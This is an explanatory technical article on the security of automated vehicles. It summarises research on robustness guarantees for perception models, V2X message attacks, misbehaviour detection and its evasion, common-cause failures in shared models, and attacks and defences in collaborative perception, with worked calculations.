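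$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28, because 90% of values from that distribution are below 1.28. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

Take $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$. Then

$$R = 0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64$$

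An attacker cannot alter the result with any change smaller than 0.64. Engineers rarely have such an exact guarantee for a perception model. Like a specification for ordinary code, it covers every input within that radius, including untested ones.

The noise that provides the guarantee also hides detail. At a standard deviation of 0.5, which is half the full brightness range, a small cyclist can disappear. Less noise preserves more detail but shrinks the radius. The software also has to estimate the probabilities from samples, so the guarantee holds only with high statistical confidence. Sampling 1,000 copies of each image at ten images a second requires 10,000 runs of the network every second. The formula guarantees that the category stays the same even when it is wrong, for example when the model takes a cyclist for background.

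### Stickers, glare and radio messages

A radius of 0.64 is small compared with the changes that can occur on a road. In a grey image of 64 by 64 pixels, an attacker who changes every pixel equally can change each by at most 0.01 and stay within the radius. A sticker that covers 5% of the image changes about 205 pixels. If it changes each by half the brightness range, the total change is $0.5 \times \sqrt{205}$, or about 7.2, which is eleven times the radius. The guarantee then doesn't apply, even though a person would still recognise the sign at once.

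Glare affects more pixels. If it brightens the whole image by 0.3, the size of the change is $0.3 \times 64$, or about 19, thirty times the radius. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment by Hsiao and colleagues in which sunlight reflected from a mirror made a classifier mistake a 30 km/h sign for an 80 km/h sign. Sunlight can also dazzle a camera when nobody has aimed it, so the limit on pixel changes is a poor way to distinguish attacks from accidents.

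Some researchers have built guarantees against adversarial patches instead, and Burbano and colleagues suggest extending the idea to printed text. Such a guarantee has to assume some limit on the patch, such as its maximum size. Each new kind of change needs its own assumption, so someone has to anticipate the change first. Backdoors are a further difficulty because the guarantee applies to the model as it is, including anything a supplier has hidden in it.

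A false radio message can add a vehicle to the car's object list without changing the camera image, so a guarantee for the camera's model does not cover that entry.

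## Wireless messages that are authentic but false

A car that receives a status message first checks its digital signature. The sender's radio computes the signature from the bits of the message and a secret number, the private key. The receiver needs the matching public key, which it gets from the sender's certificate. With $K$ for the public key, $m$ for the message and $s$ for the signature, the receiver computes

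$$\text{Verify}(K, m, s)$$

and gets a yes or a no. If somebody changes the reported speed from 50 to 80 km/h on the way, the answer is no. The certificate is also a signed statement, in which an authority confirms that the holder of the private key may take part in the network.

A successful signature check proves that an authorised device signed the exact message received. The check does not use the sender's real position, so the result is the same whether the car is at the position stated in the message or 300 metres away.

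*A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (2018) describes an American design that gives each vehicle a large number of pseudonym certificates, which don't name the vehicle, so that observers can't easily follow it. This makes it harder to exclude a vehicle, because the system has to revoke all of that vehicle's certificates without exposing its identity to the system's staff. If a vehicle holds twenty certificates valid at the same time, it can sign messages as twenty different vehicles.

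### Outsiders, insiders and broken sensors

An outsider has a radio but no valid certificate. Receivers discard any message an outsider writes, but outsiders can still jam the channel or rebroadcast messages that others have signed. They can also transmit counterfeit satellite signals, so that a legitimate car calculates a wrong position and signs it.

An insider attacker holds valid credentials. According to *CARdea* (Pesé, Tabaddor and colleagues, 2026), an attacker can become an insider by taking over either the car's V2X radio unit or the internal network that supplies it with data. An attacker who controls the internal network doesn't need to steal the private key, because the radio will sign whatever speed it receives.

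A bug or a faulty sensor may also cause a car to send false messages without any attack, as *A Practical Evaluation Method for Misbehavior Detection* points out. *Securing Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Communication Platforms* (2020) uses "misbehaviour" only for malicious senders and calls the others faulty, but notes that the literature uses the term inconsistently.

Whether a false message comes from a defect or an attack matters little to a receiver that has half a second to decide whether to brake. It matters more afterwards, because a defective car has to be repaired and an attack may have to be reported to the police. Pesé and colleagues suggest that duration is a clue, because a faulty sensor typically corrupts only a few short runs of messages, while an attacker keeps sending false ones. This won't always hold, since a car whose software has the wrong position for its antenna will misreport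 its location by the same two metres for years.

### What cryptography stops

The simplest attack is to send a false position or speed. An attacker can also replay old messages, invent vehicles that don't exist, jam the channel with noise, or delay messages.

| Attack | Sender without a certificate | Sender with a valid certificate |
|---|---|---|
| False position or speed | Signature check stops it | Passes |
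| Replay | Timestamp check stops it if the copy is old enough | Passes if the sender signs the old content again with a new timestamp |
| Invented vehicles | Signature check stops them | Pass if the sender has enough certificates |
| Jamming | No protection | No protection |
| Delay | A timestamp reveals the delay but can't undo it | Same, and the sender can also falsify its own timestamp |

A replayed message still has a valid signature, so the sender has to sign the timestamp along with the rest of the message. A receiver that accepts only messages up to half a second old will reject a recording from the previous day. An attacker can still replay a message within that half second, but a car at 50 km/h travels only 7 metres in that time, so the replayed position is only slightly out of date.

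Jamming is easy to notice because the messages stop. A car that uses radio messages only to supplement its own sensors can keep driving, though a jammer on the right frequencies may also cut a robotaxi off from its remote support staff. Delay is harder to notice than jamming.

### Late messages on a channel that seems healthy

*Analyzing the Impact of Adversarial Attacks on C-V2X–Enabled Road Safety* (Ashik and Hossain, 2026) studies an attack on the direct mode of cellular V2X. Each car reserves a free slot on the channel for a number of transmissions, usually one every 100 milliseconds. When the reservation runs out, the car either keeps the slot or looks for another.

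The attacker uses an ordinary V2X radio at normal power and priority. The standard allows intervals between transmissions as short as 1 millisecond, so the attacker can reserve many slots in quick succession. Honest cars detect these reservations and look for other slots, which become harder to find. Unlike a jammer, the attacker does not destroy messages in slots that honest cars already hold.

Network operators commonly measure the share of transmitted messages that arrive. That share stays high under this attack because a car without a slot transmits nothing, so it has no messages to lose. Ashik and Hossain instead measure the *age of information*, the time since the sender generated the newest message that the receiver has. This age grows steadily between messages and drops when a fresh one arrives.

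They simulated a three-lane motorway with 100 vehicles per kilometre at an average of 70 km/h. With 90% of the usable slots taken, the share of messages fresh enough for each service was as follows:

| Service | Maximum age | Target | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-collision warning | 100 ms | 99.99% | 84.68% |
| Emergency-brake warning | 120 ms | 99.99% | 84.94% |
| Lane-change warning | 400 ms | 99.90% | 86.06% |

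Ashik and Hossain add that the probability of exceeding the age limit for a collision warning approaches 100% over a two-second hazard. This fits the table, because if each of 20 messages has a 15.3% chance of being late, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is late is 96%. But one late message doesn't mean that the warning fails.

The effect of a late message depends on what the sender is doing. If the car ahead keeps a steady speed, the receiver can calculate its present position from an old message. If the car began braking at 7 m/s² just after sending the message, the calculated position is wrong by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 7 \times t^2$ metres after $t$ seconds. The error is 3.5 centimetres after 0.1 seconds, 56 centimetres after 0.4 seconds and 3.5 metres after one second, by which time the receiver also overestimates the car's speed by 25 km/h. A gap of a second or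 more is therefore dangerous if the car ahead is braking hard, but a single message that slightly misses the 100-millisecond limit is nearly harmless.

The percentages also need careful reading because the table compares results under attack with a target, not with results from the same road without an attacker. The study's formula gives an average age of about 200 milliseconds even if every car finds a slot immediately. That is twice the limit for forward-collision warnings, which is hard to reconcile with a system that would meet its target 99.99% of the time without an attack. The finding that the usual measure of channel health can miss this kind of attack is better supported.

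### 66 collisions without an attack, 105 with one

Few studies trace a false message through to its effect on a vehicle's movement. Gaber and colleagues did so in a simulation of 1,870 vehicles. On 150 of them, hand-written applications turned received messages into speed commands. Another 374, one in five of the total, were attackers. The researchers wrote 76 attack profiles in nine groups and simulated an hour of traffic eleven times: once without attacks, once for each group and once with all groups combined.

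| Attack group | Profiles | Vehicles that got a command from an attacked message | Collisions | Of these, associated with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 66 | 0 |
| Position and disappearance | 5 | 11 | 74 | 1 |
| Speed | 7 | 46 | 105 | 17 |
| Acceleration | 6 | 52 | 62 | 3 |
| Heading and turning rate | 19 | 34 | 75 | 0 |
| Vehicle dimensions | 18 | 49 | 66 | 0 |
| Replay and old data | 3 | 58 | 61 | 0 |
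| Flooding | 3 | 69 | 65 | 0 |
| False identities and invented vehicles | 7 | 48 | 76 | 7 |
| Attacks on specific safety applications | 8 | 20 | 60 | 1 |
| All combined | 76 | 42 | 66 | 7 |

A collision counts as associated with an attack if one of the vehicles was following a command based on an attacked message at the time. Gaber and colleagues stress that this does not prove the attack caused the collision.

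False speed reports stand out, with 59% more collisions than in the run without attacks. In one of these collisions, a stationary vehicle reported a speed of 46.19 m/s, or 166 km/h. The car behind it was moving at 0.57 m/s, and its car-following application responded to the report by requesting 18 m/s. Two seconds later, the car hit the stationary vehicle at 6.57 m/s, about 24 km/h.

The combined run had exactly as many collisions as the run without attacks, and the way attackers were assigned helps explain why. The number of attackers stayed at 374, so if the 76 profiles shared them evenly, only about 34 vehicles sent false speeds, the most harmful attack, compared with all 374 in the speed run. Traffic still changed in the combined run, which had 859 encounters in which two vehicles came within 1.5 seconds of colliding, 8% more than the 794 without attacks.

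Four kinds of attack produced fewer collisions than no attack, but most of the differences in the table could be noise. If collisions were independent events, a count of 66 would vary by about eight from run to run by chance. The rise from 66 to 105 probably isn't noise, but Gaber and colleagues ran each case once, in one traffic scenario with fixed random seeds, so they can't show how much it would vary. At most 17 of the 39 additional collisions involved a vehicle that was acting on an attacked message. The others may be knock-on effects or chance.

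In the combined run, a stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating at 1.9 m/s². Car A acted on this report and started to move, then accurately reported its own movement. Car B received A's report about a second after the false one and also pulled away. Even a perfect detector of false messages in B would not have rejected A's report, because it was authentic and A really was moving by then.

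The study ran with message security off. For most of these attacks, this has little effect on how far the results apply to real roads, because an insider's messages would pass the security check anyway. Invented vehicles would be harder to create with security on, since each would need its own certificate.

The other, more important setting is a check in the traffic simulator that normally prevents a vehicle from choosing a speed at which it would hit the one in front. The researchers disabled this check for the 150 reacting vehicles while application commands were active. The check roughly stands in for a driver's eyes or a car's radar. A real car behind a stationary vehicle would have both a radio message telling it to speed up and a camera image of the vehicle ahead. The simulation shows what happens when the car follows the message. Even without an attack, the simulation has 66 collisions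 in an hour, which makes it far more dangerous than any real town, so its collision figures aren't forecasts.

The study reports little about false emergency-braking warnings because they led to only five of the speed requests that the vehicles carried out in the application run and two in the combined run.

### Checking the content

The stationary vehicle that claimed to be doing 166 km/h would have been easy to catch, because a car at that speed moves 46 metres between messages sent a second apart, and this one hadn't moved. Misbehaviour detection often starts with rules of this kind. One rule compares the reported speed with the change in reported position, and another rejects a sender whose claimed position is too far away for its signal to have arrived. Van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2018), in *VeReMi*, found that the two rules complement each other because they catch different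 attacks.

The rules need tolerances, since satellite positions are never exact. They also work best on a series of messages. According to *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022), a single implausible message most likely doesn't count as misbehaviour, and a detector looks for a pattern of failures over time. But an urgent hazard warning may come from a sender the car has never heard from before, and the car has to react at once.

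Researchers commonly train detectors on the VeReMi datasets. The original has 225 simulations of 100 seconds each, with traffic modelled on Luxembourg. Between 10% and 30% of the vehicles falsify their position, for instance by adding a fixed offset or pretending to have stopped. A later edition covers 19 kinds of attack, each with 30% misbehaving vehicles, according to *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024). Both datasets are recordings, so a detector can classify the messages but can't change what any vehicle does next.

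Pesé and colleagues combine rules with a trained model. A quick check inside the car compares position, speed and acceleration with one another and passes doubtful cases to the model, which can run at the roadside or in a data centre. In 108 hours of simulated traffic with seven kinds of attack, the system detected 95.35% of the anomalies on average and raised false alarms in 0.55% of harmless cases. The check in the car is fast enough to be practical, taking about 0.1 milliseconds on a cheap small computer.

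The researchers acknowledge that the check in the car may not detect an attack that falsifies all three quantities so that they agree with one another. They propose comparing the strength of the radio signal with the claimed distance, but leave experiments on such attacks to future work.

Tests outside simulators are still rare. In September 2025 the French research institute IRT SystemX presented misbehaviour detection it had developed with Renault's electric-car subsidiary Ampere and other partners (*Demonstrate the resilience of mobility services on a real vehicle*, 2025).

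### 1,800 false alarms an hour

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce an unmanageable number of false alarms in traffic. If 50 vehicles in range each send ten messages a second, a car receives 500 messages a second, or 1.8 million an hour. A detector that wrongly rejects 0.1% of them raises 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds.

How many alarms are genuine depends on how common false messages are. Take a detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly rejects 0.1% of the true ones:

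| Share of messages that are false | Genuine alarms per hour | False alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 513,000 | 1,260 | 99.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,710 | 1,798 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.7 | 1,800 | 0.1% |

The 30% in the top row roughly matches the later VeReMi data. A developer who tests on that data will see that nearly every alarm is right. Attackers will presumably be very rare on a real road, so nearly all of the same detector's alarms will be wrong there.

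The 0.55% false-alarm rate reported by Pesé and colleagues can't be used directly in this table because their in-car check evaluates short runs of messages rather than single ones. If the rate applied to runs of ten messages, the same traffic would still produce 990 false alarms an hour.

Requiring several suspicious messages in a row would remove most of these alarms if the errors were independent, but they tend to cluster, like a camera's misses. A car leaving a tunnel may report a wrong position for several seconds until its satellite receiver recovers, and each of those messages will look suspicious.

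Discarding one status message does little harm if the next arrives a tenth of a second later, but the response gets harsher as alarms accumulate. In the design by Pesé and colleagues, the car ignores a sender whose anomalies persist, and the American certificate system accepts reports of misbehaviour and can revoke a vehicle's certificates. A detector accurate enough for dropping single messages may not be accurate enough for excluding vehicles.

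### Getting past the detector

An attacker who knows that a detector is checking its messages can stay within the detector's tolerances. If a rule allows the movement reported in each message to differ by up to 20 centimetres from what the car's reported speed implies, an attacker sending ten messages a second can shift its false position sideways by 2 metres every second without any single message breaking the rule. It would appear to be in the next lane, 3.5 metres away, in less than two seconds.

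This weakness has nothing to do with machine learning. The engineer who wrote the rule can use its threshold to calculate the greatest possible drift, then add a second rule that limits the total drift. A trained detector usually has no threshold that allows this calculation, so researchers have to look for its weak spots by experiment.

Sedar and Kalalas (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, studied gaps in the data. Lorries and buildings block some messages, so a detector often works with incomplete input. The study compared two trained detectors. One uses reinforcement learning and takes its earlier decisions into account. Its training penalises a missed attack more than a false alarm. The other, XGBoost, adds up the results of many decision trees and classifies each stretch of messages separately.

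They score the detectors with a measure called F1. With $R$ for the share of false messages that a detector catches and $P$ for the share of its alarms that are right, it is

$$F_1 = \frac{2RP}{R+P}$$

With complete data, the reinforcement-learning detector scored between 0.97 and 1.0 (1 is perfect) on false positions and speeds, but only 0.82 on correct messages that were deliberately delayed. XGBoost scored 0.55 on the delayed messages. When 20% of the values were missing at random, the scores for detecting a sender that repeats one fixed position fell from 0.98 to 0.58 for the reinforcement-learning detector and from 0.88 to 0.59 for XGBoost.

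Sedar and Kalalas then tested an attacker who exploits the missing data. The attacker knows the averages and normal spread of honest data, but not the detector's parameters, and fills in the missing values with numbers that blend in. The test used vehicles that send random speeds, an attack both detectors had caught almost perfectly. Depending on how much data was missing and in what pattern, the attacker evaded the reinforcement-learning detector in 58% to 78% of attempts and XGBoost in 0.3% to 35%.

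Most of the evasion attempts succeeded, yet the reinforcement-learning detector still classified 88% to 93% of all messages correctly during these attacks. A developer who tracked only overall accuracy would see a modest decline.

XGBoost was the weaker detector in another experiment, where the attacker suppressed information in complete data. As the attack grew stronger, the reinforcement-learning detector's score declined slowly from 1.0 to 0.93, but XGBoost's dropped abruptly to 0.83, mostly because it began to reject honest vehicles. Neither detector was more robust to both attacks, and an attacker can choose either attack.

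These experiments all used recorded data. Sedar and Kalalas assume that the attacker can place values in the gaps of the detector's input, but don't show how someone with a roadside radio would do that. The evasion rates are therefore better evidence of the detectors' weaknesses than of the danger on a particular road.

### One parked car and a set of traffic lights

False messages can also mislead a system that contains no trained model. In *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018) examined a signal controller sponsored by the US Department of Transportation. The controller uses status messages to estimate when each car will arrive, then calculates the sequence of green lights that causes the least total delay. It uses hand-written traffic models and dynamic programming, a standard way to find the best sequence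 of steps. In tests at real junctions in Arizona and California, it had reduced total delay by 26.6%.

The researchers gave the attacker a single vehicle with a valid certificate and let it falsify only its position and speed. In simulation, this one vehicle increased total delay by as much as 68.1%. In that worst case, drivers waited 23.4% longer than they would have without the new system ($0.734 \times 1.681 = 1.234$).

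The researchers found that one vehicle among more than a hundred could have so much influence because of a compromise in the design. The roadside computer has five to seven seconds to finish a plan, so the developers limited how many steps ahead it looks. Within that limit, the program first chooses the plans that leave the fewest cars unserved and only then minimises the delay. A single car that claims it will arrive very late can therefore determine the plan for everybody.

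A faster computer would remove this weakness, but the controller has a second one. As long as fewer than 95% of cars have radios, it has to estimate where the rest are from the cars that transmit. An attacker can manipulate that estimate so that it includes a queue that doesn't exist. The team filmed an hour of traffic at a real junction and simulated the attack with the same flow of cars. In the simulation, left-turn queues spilled over and blocked whole approaches, and during the jam 22% of vehicles took more than seven minutes to make a trip that normally takes half a minute.

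The attack was designed to cause congestion, and no crashes occurred in the study. It is still useful for comparing trained and conventional software, because Chen and colleagues could trace one car's large influence to a specific design choice. That is much harder with a controller whose behaviour comes from training. They recommend algorithms that cope better with missing vehicles, faster roadside computers and, according to a summary of the study, checking the messages against data from sensors that the road operator controls and the sender does not.

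### What a radio can reveal

A car that ignored all messages would be safe from false ones, but it would give up information that its own sensors can't supply. For example, four cars are travelling in a line at 50 km/h when the first brakes hard. The next two drivers each take a second to react, so the fourth car, which can see only the third, gets its first sign of trouble after two seconds. A radio message would reach it in about a tenth of a second, so it would travel 26 metres less before being warned.

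One way for the car to keep much of this benefit is to let messages make it more cautious but never less, so that no radio report could make it accelerate towards an object its camera can see. This rule would have prevented the collision with the stationary vehicle in the simulation by Gaber and colleagues. Under the same rule, the car would never treat a lack of messages as evidence of a clear road, which is sensible anyway because few vehicles have radios and a jammer can block those that do.

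False messages could then still cause needless braking, but the braking need not be hard. Suppose a message reports the hidden cyclist at the junction with the lorry while the car is 40 metres away. If the car slows gently at 2 m/s², it reaches 30 km/h after 31 metres. If the cyclist then appears, the car can stop within the remaining 9 metres, because it needs about 7.5 metres, including the 0.3-second delay. If the message was false, a driver following 10 metres behind who reacts a second late will remain more than 4 metres from the car.

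## Errors shared by many vehicles

A flaw in a trained model affects every car that runs it, including cars in other cities, whereas a false radio message can mislead only the cars within range. Safety engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one cause makes several supposedly separate components or vehicles fail together. Vehicles can share a model's errors by running the same model, using each other's sensor data or training a model together.

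### One in 100 million, or one in 100,000

Suppose a car has two channels for detecting obstacles, and either can trigger the brakes. Each fails once in 10,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the car needs to brake. If the failures are independent, both channels fail on the same demand with a probability of

$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-8}$$

or once in 100 million. Now suppose that 10% of each channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other channel. With $p$ for the failure probability of one channel and $\beta$ for the shared fraction, the probability that both fail is

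$$P = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2$$

The first term is $10^{-5}$ and the second is less than $10^{-8}$, so nearly all double failures come from the shared cause. They happen about once in 100,000 demands, a thousand times the rate given by the first calculation. Even if engineers reduce the shared fraction to 1%, the rate is still one in a million. A third channel with the same weakness would barely lower the rate, because it would shrink only the second term.

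If a camera and a radar each miss 1% of obstacles independently, both miss the same obstacle 0.01% of the time. If a shared cause accounts for a tenth of each sensor's misses, that rate rises to 0.11%. Heavy rain can be a shared cause, and so can training data. Developers may train the networks for both sensors on recordings from the same drives. If those recordings contain hardly any cyclists towing trailers, both networks may miss such a cyclist, even though the sensors work on different physical principles and neither is broken.

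Developers can estimate $\beta$ by counting the test scenes in which both networks fail. But if the test scenes come from the same drives as the training data, they will lack the same cyclists, and the estimate will be too low.

### A thousand cars with one model

Cars in a fleet are not backups for each other, so the risk from a shared software version is that many cars fail at once. If each of 1,000 cars has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, the fleet averages one failure a day whether or not the failures share a cause. If the failures are independent, the chance of more than ten on the same day is about one in 100 million. If they all come from one condition that occurs on one day in 1,000, such as very unusual weather, all 1,000 cars fail on that day and none fail on any other. Someone who watched this second fleet for a year would have a 69% chance of seeing no failures.

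In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an angle across two lanes, and the software in both cars mispredicted where the pickup would go. Waymo later recalled the software in 444 vehicles. Shared software can also stop many cars at once without a crash.

Copies of ordinary software share their bugs too. Before the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up in 1996, its backup guidance computer failed, and less than a tenth of a second later the main one, running the same program, failed for the same reason. Writing the program twice helps less than one might expect. In an experiment John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported in 1986, students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of one program. In more than 1,000 of a million tests, at least two versions failed on the same input, far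 more often than if the versions had failed independently.

Training didn't create this problem, but it makes the shared fraction harder to judge. Engineers can read two hand-written programs to check whether both rely on the same assumption, but they can't do that with two neural networks. Separate teams may well have started from the same public images or the same pre-trained model. The evidence from attacks is mixed. On the parking-structure roof, attacks designed on public models worked in only two of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, which suggests that the cars' models did not share most of the weaknesses those attacks exploited.

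### What vehicles can share

In *collaborative perception*, vehicles share perception data so that each can detect objects outside its own sensors' view. A vehicle can send raw sensor data, an intermediate result from its neural network, or only a list of detected objects, as in a shared-object message.

Raw data preserves the most detail but needs the most bandwidth. *CP-FREEZER* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of one LiDAR scan as 4 megabytes. At ten scans a second, each vehicle would need 320 megabits per second. A 20 MHz V2X channel carries at most tens of megabits per second, shared by all the vehicles in range.

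The intermediate result is a feature map, a grid seen from above whose cells hold numbers that only a compatible network can interpret. In most current research, the sender transmits this map. Doing so saves bandwidth only if the sender compresses the map or leaves out most of it. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) uses a grid of 704 by 200 cells with 64 numbers each. These total about 9 million numbers, which would take up more space than the scan. Some systems therefore send only the cells that look most useful to the receiver. *GLST* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker can place false content in those cells, which the system will then prioritize.

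An object list is much smaller, at about 2 kilobytes for fifty objects with ten numbers each. Vehicles with completely different neural networks can exchange such lists, but a faint trace that the sender's network discarded never reaches the receiver, which might have recognised it in combination with its own data.

The type of data vehicles share also affects how easily an attacker can mislead the receiver. An attacker only has to write a false entry to falsify an object list. Falsifying a raw scan is harder, because the points have to look as if a real LiDAR had measured them. Feature maps are harder still to falsify by hand, but the vehicles that exchange them usually run the same model, so an attacker who owns one of these vehicles has a copy to test attacks on. Errors can also spread without an attacker, as when a truthful message misled a simulated car into pulling away.

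### Inventing and erasing objects

*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) tested what one dishonest vehicle with valid credentials can do. In each simulated scene, three to five vehicles shared data, and the attacker tried to add or remove an object less than 30 metres from the victim. There were 300 scenes for each goal.

| What the vehicles share | False object appears | Real object disappears |
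|---|---|---|
| Raw scans | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Feature maps | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Object lists | 98.7% | 0.3% |

When vehicles share object lists, an attacker can hardly erase any object, because the entry from any honest vehicle that sees it remains. Adding a false object counts as a success if the object overlaps the intended place at all, which is a lenient criterion.

For the real-road part of the study, Zhang and colleagues recorded eight scenes with three LiDAR-equipped cars at Mcity, a test town in Michigan. They applied the attacks to the recordings and fed the results to Baidu's Apollo driving software, so the dangerous manoeuvres happened only in software. In one scene, a non-existent car appeared in 76% of frames over five seconds, and Apollo stopped to let it pass. In another, Apollo was pulling out of a parking space while a car approached from behind. The attack hid that car for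 the first 45 of 50 frames, and Apollo reported a collision.

Their defence relies on agreement among vehicles. Each vehicle also sends a map that marks the ground around it as free, occupied or unknown. The receiver raises an alarm if it detects a car on ground that another vehicle reports as free, or nothing on ground reported as occupied. The abstract gives a detection rate of 91.5%, but the detailed simulation results range from 81% to 84%.

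This check needs only one honest vehicle that can see the place in question, but identifying the liar by vote requires an honest majority. The check is weakest when only one vehicle can see behind the lorry, which is also when collaborative perception is most useful, because no other vehicle can contradict what it reports.

### Half a metre at a time

The map check also misses most small shifts in a car's position. It caught only 4.6% of those under half a metre, because a car shifted that little still covers most of the ground it really occupies. Zhang and colleagues (2026) used such shifts to make the victim's software mispredict a neighbouring car's path. The tracking code treats a series of small shifts as movement, and the prediction stage extends that movement into a lane change that never happens.

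In simulated traffic, the predicted path came within 3 metres of the victim in 19% to 50% of scenes, depending on the networks and what the attacker knew. In recordings from real vehicles, it did so in 7% to 11% of scenes.

The team then ran the attack in the CARLA simulator with a car that reacted to what it perceived. In 9 of 12 runs, the car braked on a clear road and slowed by an average of 11.7 km/h within a second, a deceleration of about 3.3 m/s², which is less than half that of hard braking. In another ten runs, the attacker made a stopped vehicle appear to be outside the lane, and the car braked late in four of them. In the worst case, it came within 0.1 seconds of a collision at 22 km/h. Only the victim and the attacker shared data, so no honest third vehicle could weaken the attacker's influence.

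In one test, giving vehicles different models did not prevent a shared error. The attack moved the detected object accurately in 87.5% of cases when the attacker practised on one model and the victim ran another, compared with 73.3% when both ran the same model. However, the attack may have carried over because the system translates both models' features into a common format so that the vehicles can cooperate.

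The proposed defence compares features only around the objects that affect the car's plan, instead of averaging over the whole map. It detected 58% to 84% of attack scenes in simulated traffic and about half on real recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. In the simulator, it detected all 22 attacks. These tests involved one dishonest vehicle. A weaker version of the attack reduced the detection rate to between 9% and 15% and still succeeded in 42% to 68% of simulated single-frame cases.

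### Delaying the result

Collaborative perception can also fail by taking too long. In an attack designed by Wang and colleagues, one vehicle sent features that made the victim's detector propose far too many objects. The software compares the proposals in pairs to remove duplicates, so ten times as many proposals can take about a hundred times as long.

The researchers fed simulated traffic data to the computer of a real test vehicle, without driving the vehicle. Four published perception programs normally took 0.04 to 0.05 seconds per frame. Under attack, they averaged between 1.0 and 4.1 seconds, enough time for a car at 50 km/h to travel 14 to 57 metres. The abstract gives a figure of more than three seconds, but only one of the four programs averaged that much. On a much faster graphics processor, the averages under attack were between 0.5 and 1.7 seconds.

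ROBOSAC, a defence designed against false objects, tries different subsets of the senders until the combined result agrees with the car's own perception. It restored much of the accuracy but made the delay worse, because it ran the slowed program repeatedly. For one program, the extra delay rose from 81 to 778 times the normal processing time. Limiting the number of proposals helped only partly and risks discarding real objects.

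An ordinary timer that discards shared results when they arrive late may be a better answer, provided the car also runs its own perception separately. The car would lose the view behind the lorry, as it would if somebody jammed the radio, but it would keep its own view however many vehicles were dishonest. The carmaker would have to pay for a computer that can run both programs without one slowing the other.

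### Making an honest car look dishonest

Agreement checks treat a vehicle that contradicts the others as probably sending false data. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this assumption even though every vehicle accurately reports what it detects. The attack uses an object that a detector recognises as a car from the side but tends to miss from behind. A vehicle behind the object reports nothing there, the others report a car, and the defence treats the vehicle that disagrees as untrustworthy.

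In the most successful combination of object, detector and defence, the defence marked the honest vehicle as untrustworthy in 87.76% of simulated scenarios. With an ordinary car in place of the object, the rate was 12.93%. On recordings from real roads, the rates were 55% and 28%. The effect on perception was much smaller. Average precision, a standard score for object detection with a maximum of 100, fell by at most 6 points over the full set of simulated scenarios. Even excluding the honest vehicle from every frame lowered the score by only 5 to 11 points, because the remaining vehicles detected most of the same objects.

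The researchers also built two full-size prototypes and scanned them on a closed road with all vehicles parked. A detector recognised a vehicle from the side and missed it from behind, as intended. This shows that the object can fool a detector, but not what would happen in moving traffic.

The trick rarely worked on ROBOSAC, which compares whole scenes, so one disputed object changes the result little. For the same reason, ROBOSAC may miss a single false car. Liu and colleagues find this trade-off in several defences. Defences that react to small contradictions are generally easier to turn against an honest vehicle.

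One proposed remedy is for each vehicle to mark the places where its own perception is uncertain, so that other vehicles ignore those places when they judge its honesty. In the most successful combination, this reduced the rate of wrongful distrust from 87.76% to about 29%. But the remedy works only if every vehicle is honest, since a dishonest one could mark the place it had falsified.

### When several vehicles lie

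He et al. compared defences against one to four dishonest vehicles in simulated traffic. The dishonest vehicles altered their feature maps independently, and the receiving car could trust its own data. The table gives average precision, which was 91 without an attack.

| Dishonest vehicles | No defence | ROBOSAC | LUCIA | GLST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 49 | 85 | 82 |
| 2 | 22 | 75 | 25 | 79 |
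| 3 | 17 | 66 | 13 | 67 |
| 4 | 9 | 50 | 11 | 67 |

LUCIA gives less weight to vehicles whose features differ from the rest. This works well against one attacker but fails against two, because attackers who alter their data in similar ways resemble each other and so appear trustworthy. GLST, the researchers' own method, also looks for local deviations and compares the layout of each map with the receiving car's own. It still works against four attackers, though less well than against one. ROBOSAC, oddly, does better against two attackers than against one, so small differences in the table may not be meaningful.

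The receiving car's own data may also be false, for example if an attacker aims a laser at its LiDAR. Yu, Wu and colleagues (*All Vehicles Can Lie*, 2026) therefore trust no vehicle and compare each result with the one from the previous frame. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between successive results is about 0.8 in normal driving but rarely exceeds 0.3 under attack.

For each frame, the software splits the vehicles into two groups, runs perception for each group and checks both results against the last frame it accepted. If the split is random, each dishonest vehicle has an even chance of being in the other group. With $k$ dishonest vehicles, a group is therefore free of them with a probability of about $2^{-k}$. If $\eta$ is the share of checks that pass, the software can estimate

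$$k \approx \log_2 \frac{1}{\eta}$$

If a quarter of the checks pass, two vehicles are probably dishonest, and the suspects are those that have never been in a group that passed.

In simulations with five vehicles, the method identified every dishonest vehicle in an average of two to four frames, even when four of the five were dishonest. With two dishonest vehicles, it wrongly accused honest ones at a rate of 6%. One attack by two vehicles reduced average precision from 81 to 17, and the defence raised it to 69. A car that relied only on its own sensors scored 56, so sharing data was still worthwhile with the defence in place.

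The method gets much slower in larger groups. It needed about 100 frames with 15 vehicles and up to 500 with 20, which at ten frames a second is about 10 seconds and up to 50 seconds. It also assumes that the first frame is correct and that the same vehicles stay dishonest. It would probably miss the half-metre shifts, because they change one object slightly and leave the rest of the scene unchanged.

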